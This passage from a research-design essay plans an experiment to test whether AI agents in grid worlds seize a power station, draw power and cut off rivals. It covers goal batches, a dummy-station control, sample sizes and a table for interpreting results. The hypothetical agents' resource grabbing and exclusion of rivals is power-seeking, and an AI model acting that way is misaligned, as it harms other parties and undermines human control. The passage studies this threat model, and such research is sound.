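The 125 combinations are enough to show, for example, whether rivals matter only when the prize is large. The experiment should follow one particular object because agents can converge on having a tool without converging on the same tool. If each tool is useful for a random fifth of goals, the share of goals served by at least one tool rises from 20% with one tool to 97% with 16, while the share served by any given tool stays at 20%.

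The experimenter should use three batches of goals. The first would assign an independent random value to each final arrangement of the grid. The second would give similar arrangements similar values and include goals that an agent can fully satisfy. For the third, the experimenter would train agents on various tasks in grids without a power station, then move them to grids that have one.

In each grid, the experimenter would record breadth, risk tolerance and extent. Breadth is the share of goals that lead an agent to take the station. Risk tolerance is the highest risk of destruction an agent will accept to take it. Extent is how much power the agent then draws and how many rivals it cuts off.

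Several controls would keep other effects out of the results:

- *A dummy station.* Some grids would have a station that does nothing. If 70% of agents take a working station and 20% end up holding a dummy because it was on their way, only the difference of 50 points comes from the station's usefulness.
- *Two ways of adding rivals.* In one, the rivals share a fixed supply of resources. In the other, each brings its own. Comparing them separates the effect of rivals from the effect of scarcity.
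- *A check on planning.* Larger grids are harder to plan in, so a fall in breadth might only mean that the agents got lost. The experimenter should solve some of the large grids exactly and compare.
- *A change of scale.* Multiplying every payoff and cost by ten should change nothing for agents that maximize expected utility. If it does, something is wrong with the program.

The number of grids matters as much as the number of goals. If breadth typically differs by 20 percentage points between grids, then an average over 25 grids is uncertain by about 8 points either way, no matter how many goals the experimenter tries in each. With 400 grids, the uncertainty is about 2 points.

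The experimenter should decide in advance how to interpret the results, and should judge tools, rivals and prizes separately, since the claim could hold for only some of them.

| Result as the variable increases | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| All three measures rise, for every batch of goals and under several rules for generating grids | Strong support |
| Breadth rises but the acceptable risk falls | Support for breadth only |
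| Breadth rises just as much with the dummy station | Against: the station's usefulness isn't the cause |
| Breadth rises and then falls | Against a general trend, though it may hold within a range |
| Breadth rises under one rule for generating grids and falls under another | Against any claim about environments in general |
| Breadth rises for random goals but not for trained agents | Little bearing on the systems people build |

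Even strong support would apply only to grids like the ones the program generates. To generalize beyond those grids, researchers would need to sample the environments in which people actually use agents. Companies that run agents record the tasks they assign, the tools they provide and the other agents involved. Researchers could randomly sample those tasks, rebuild them in isolation, and add tools or rivals one at a time.
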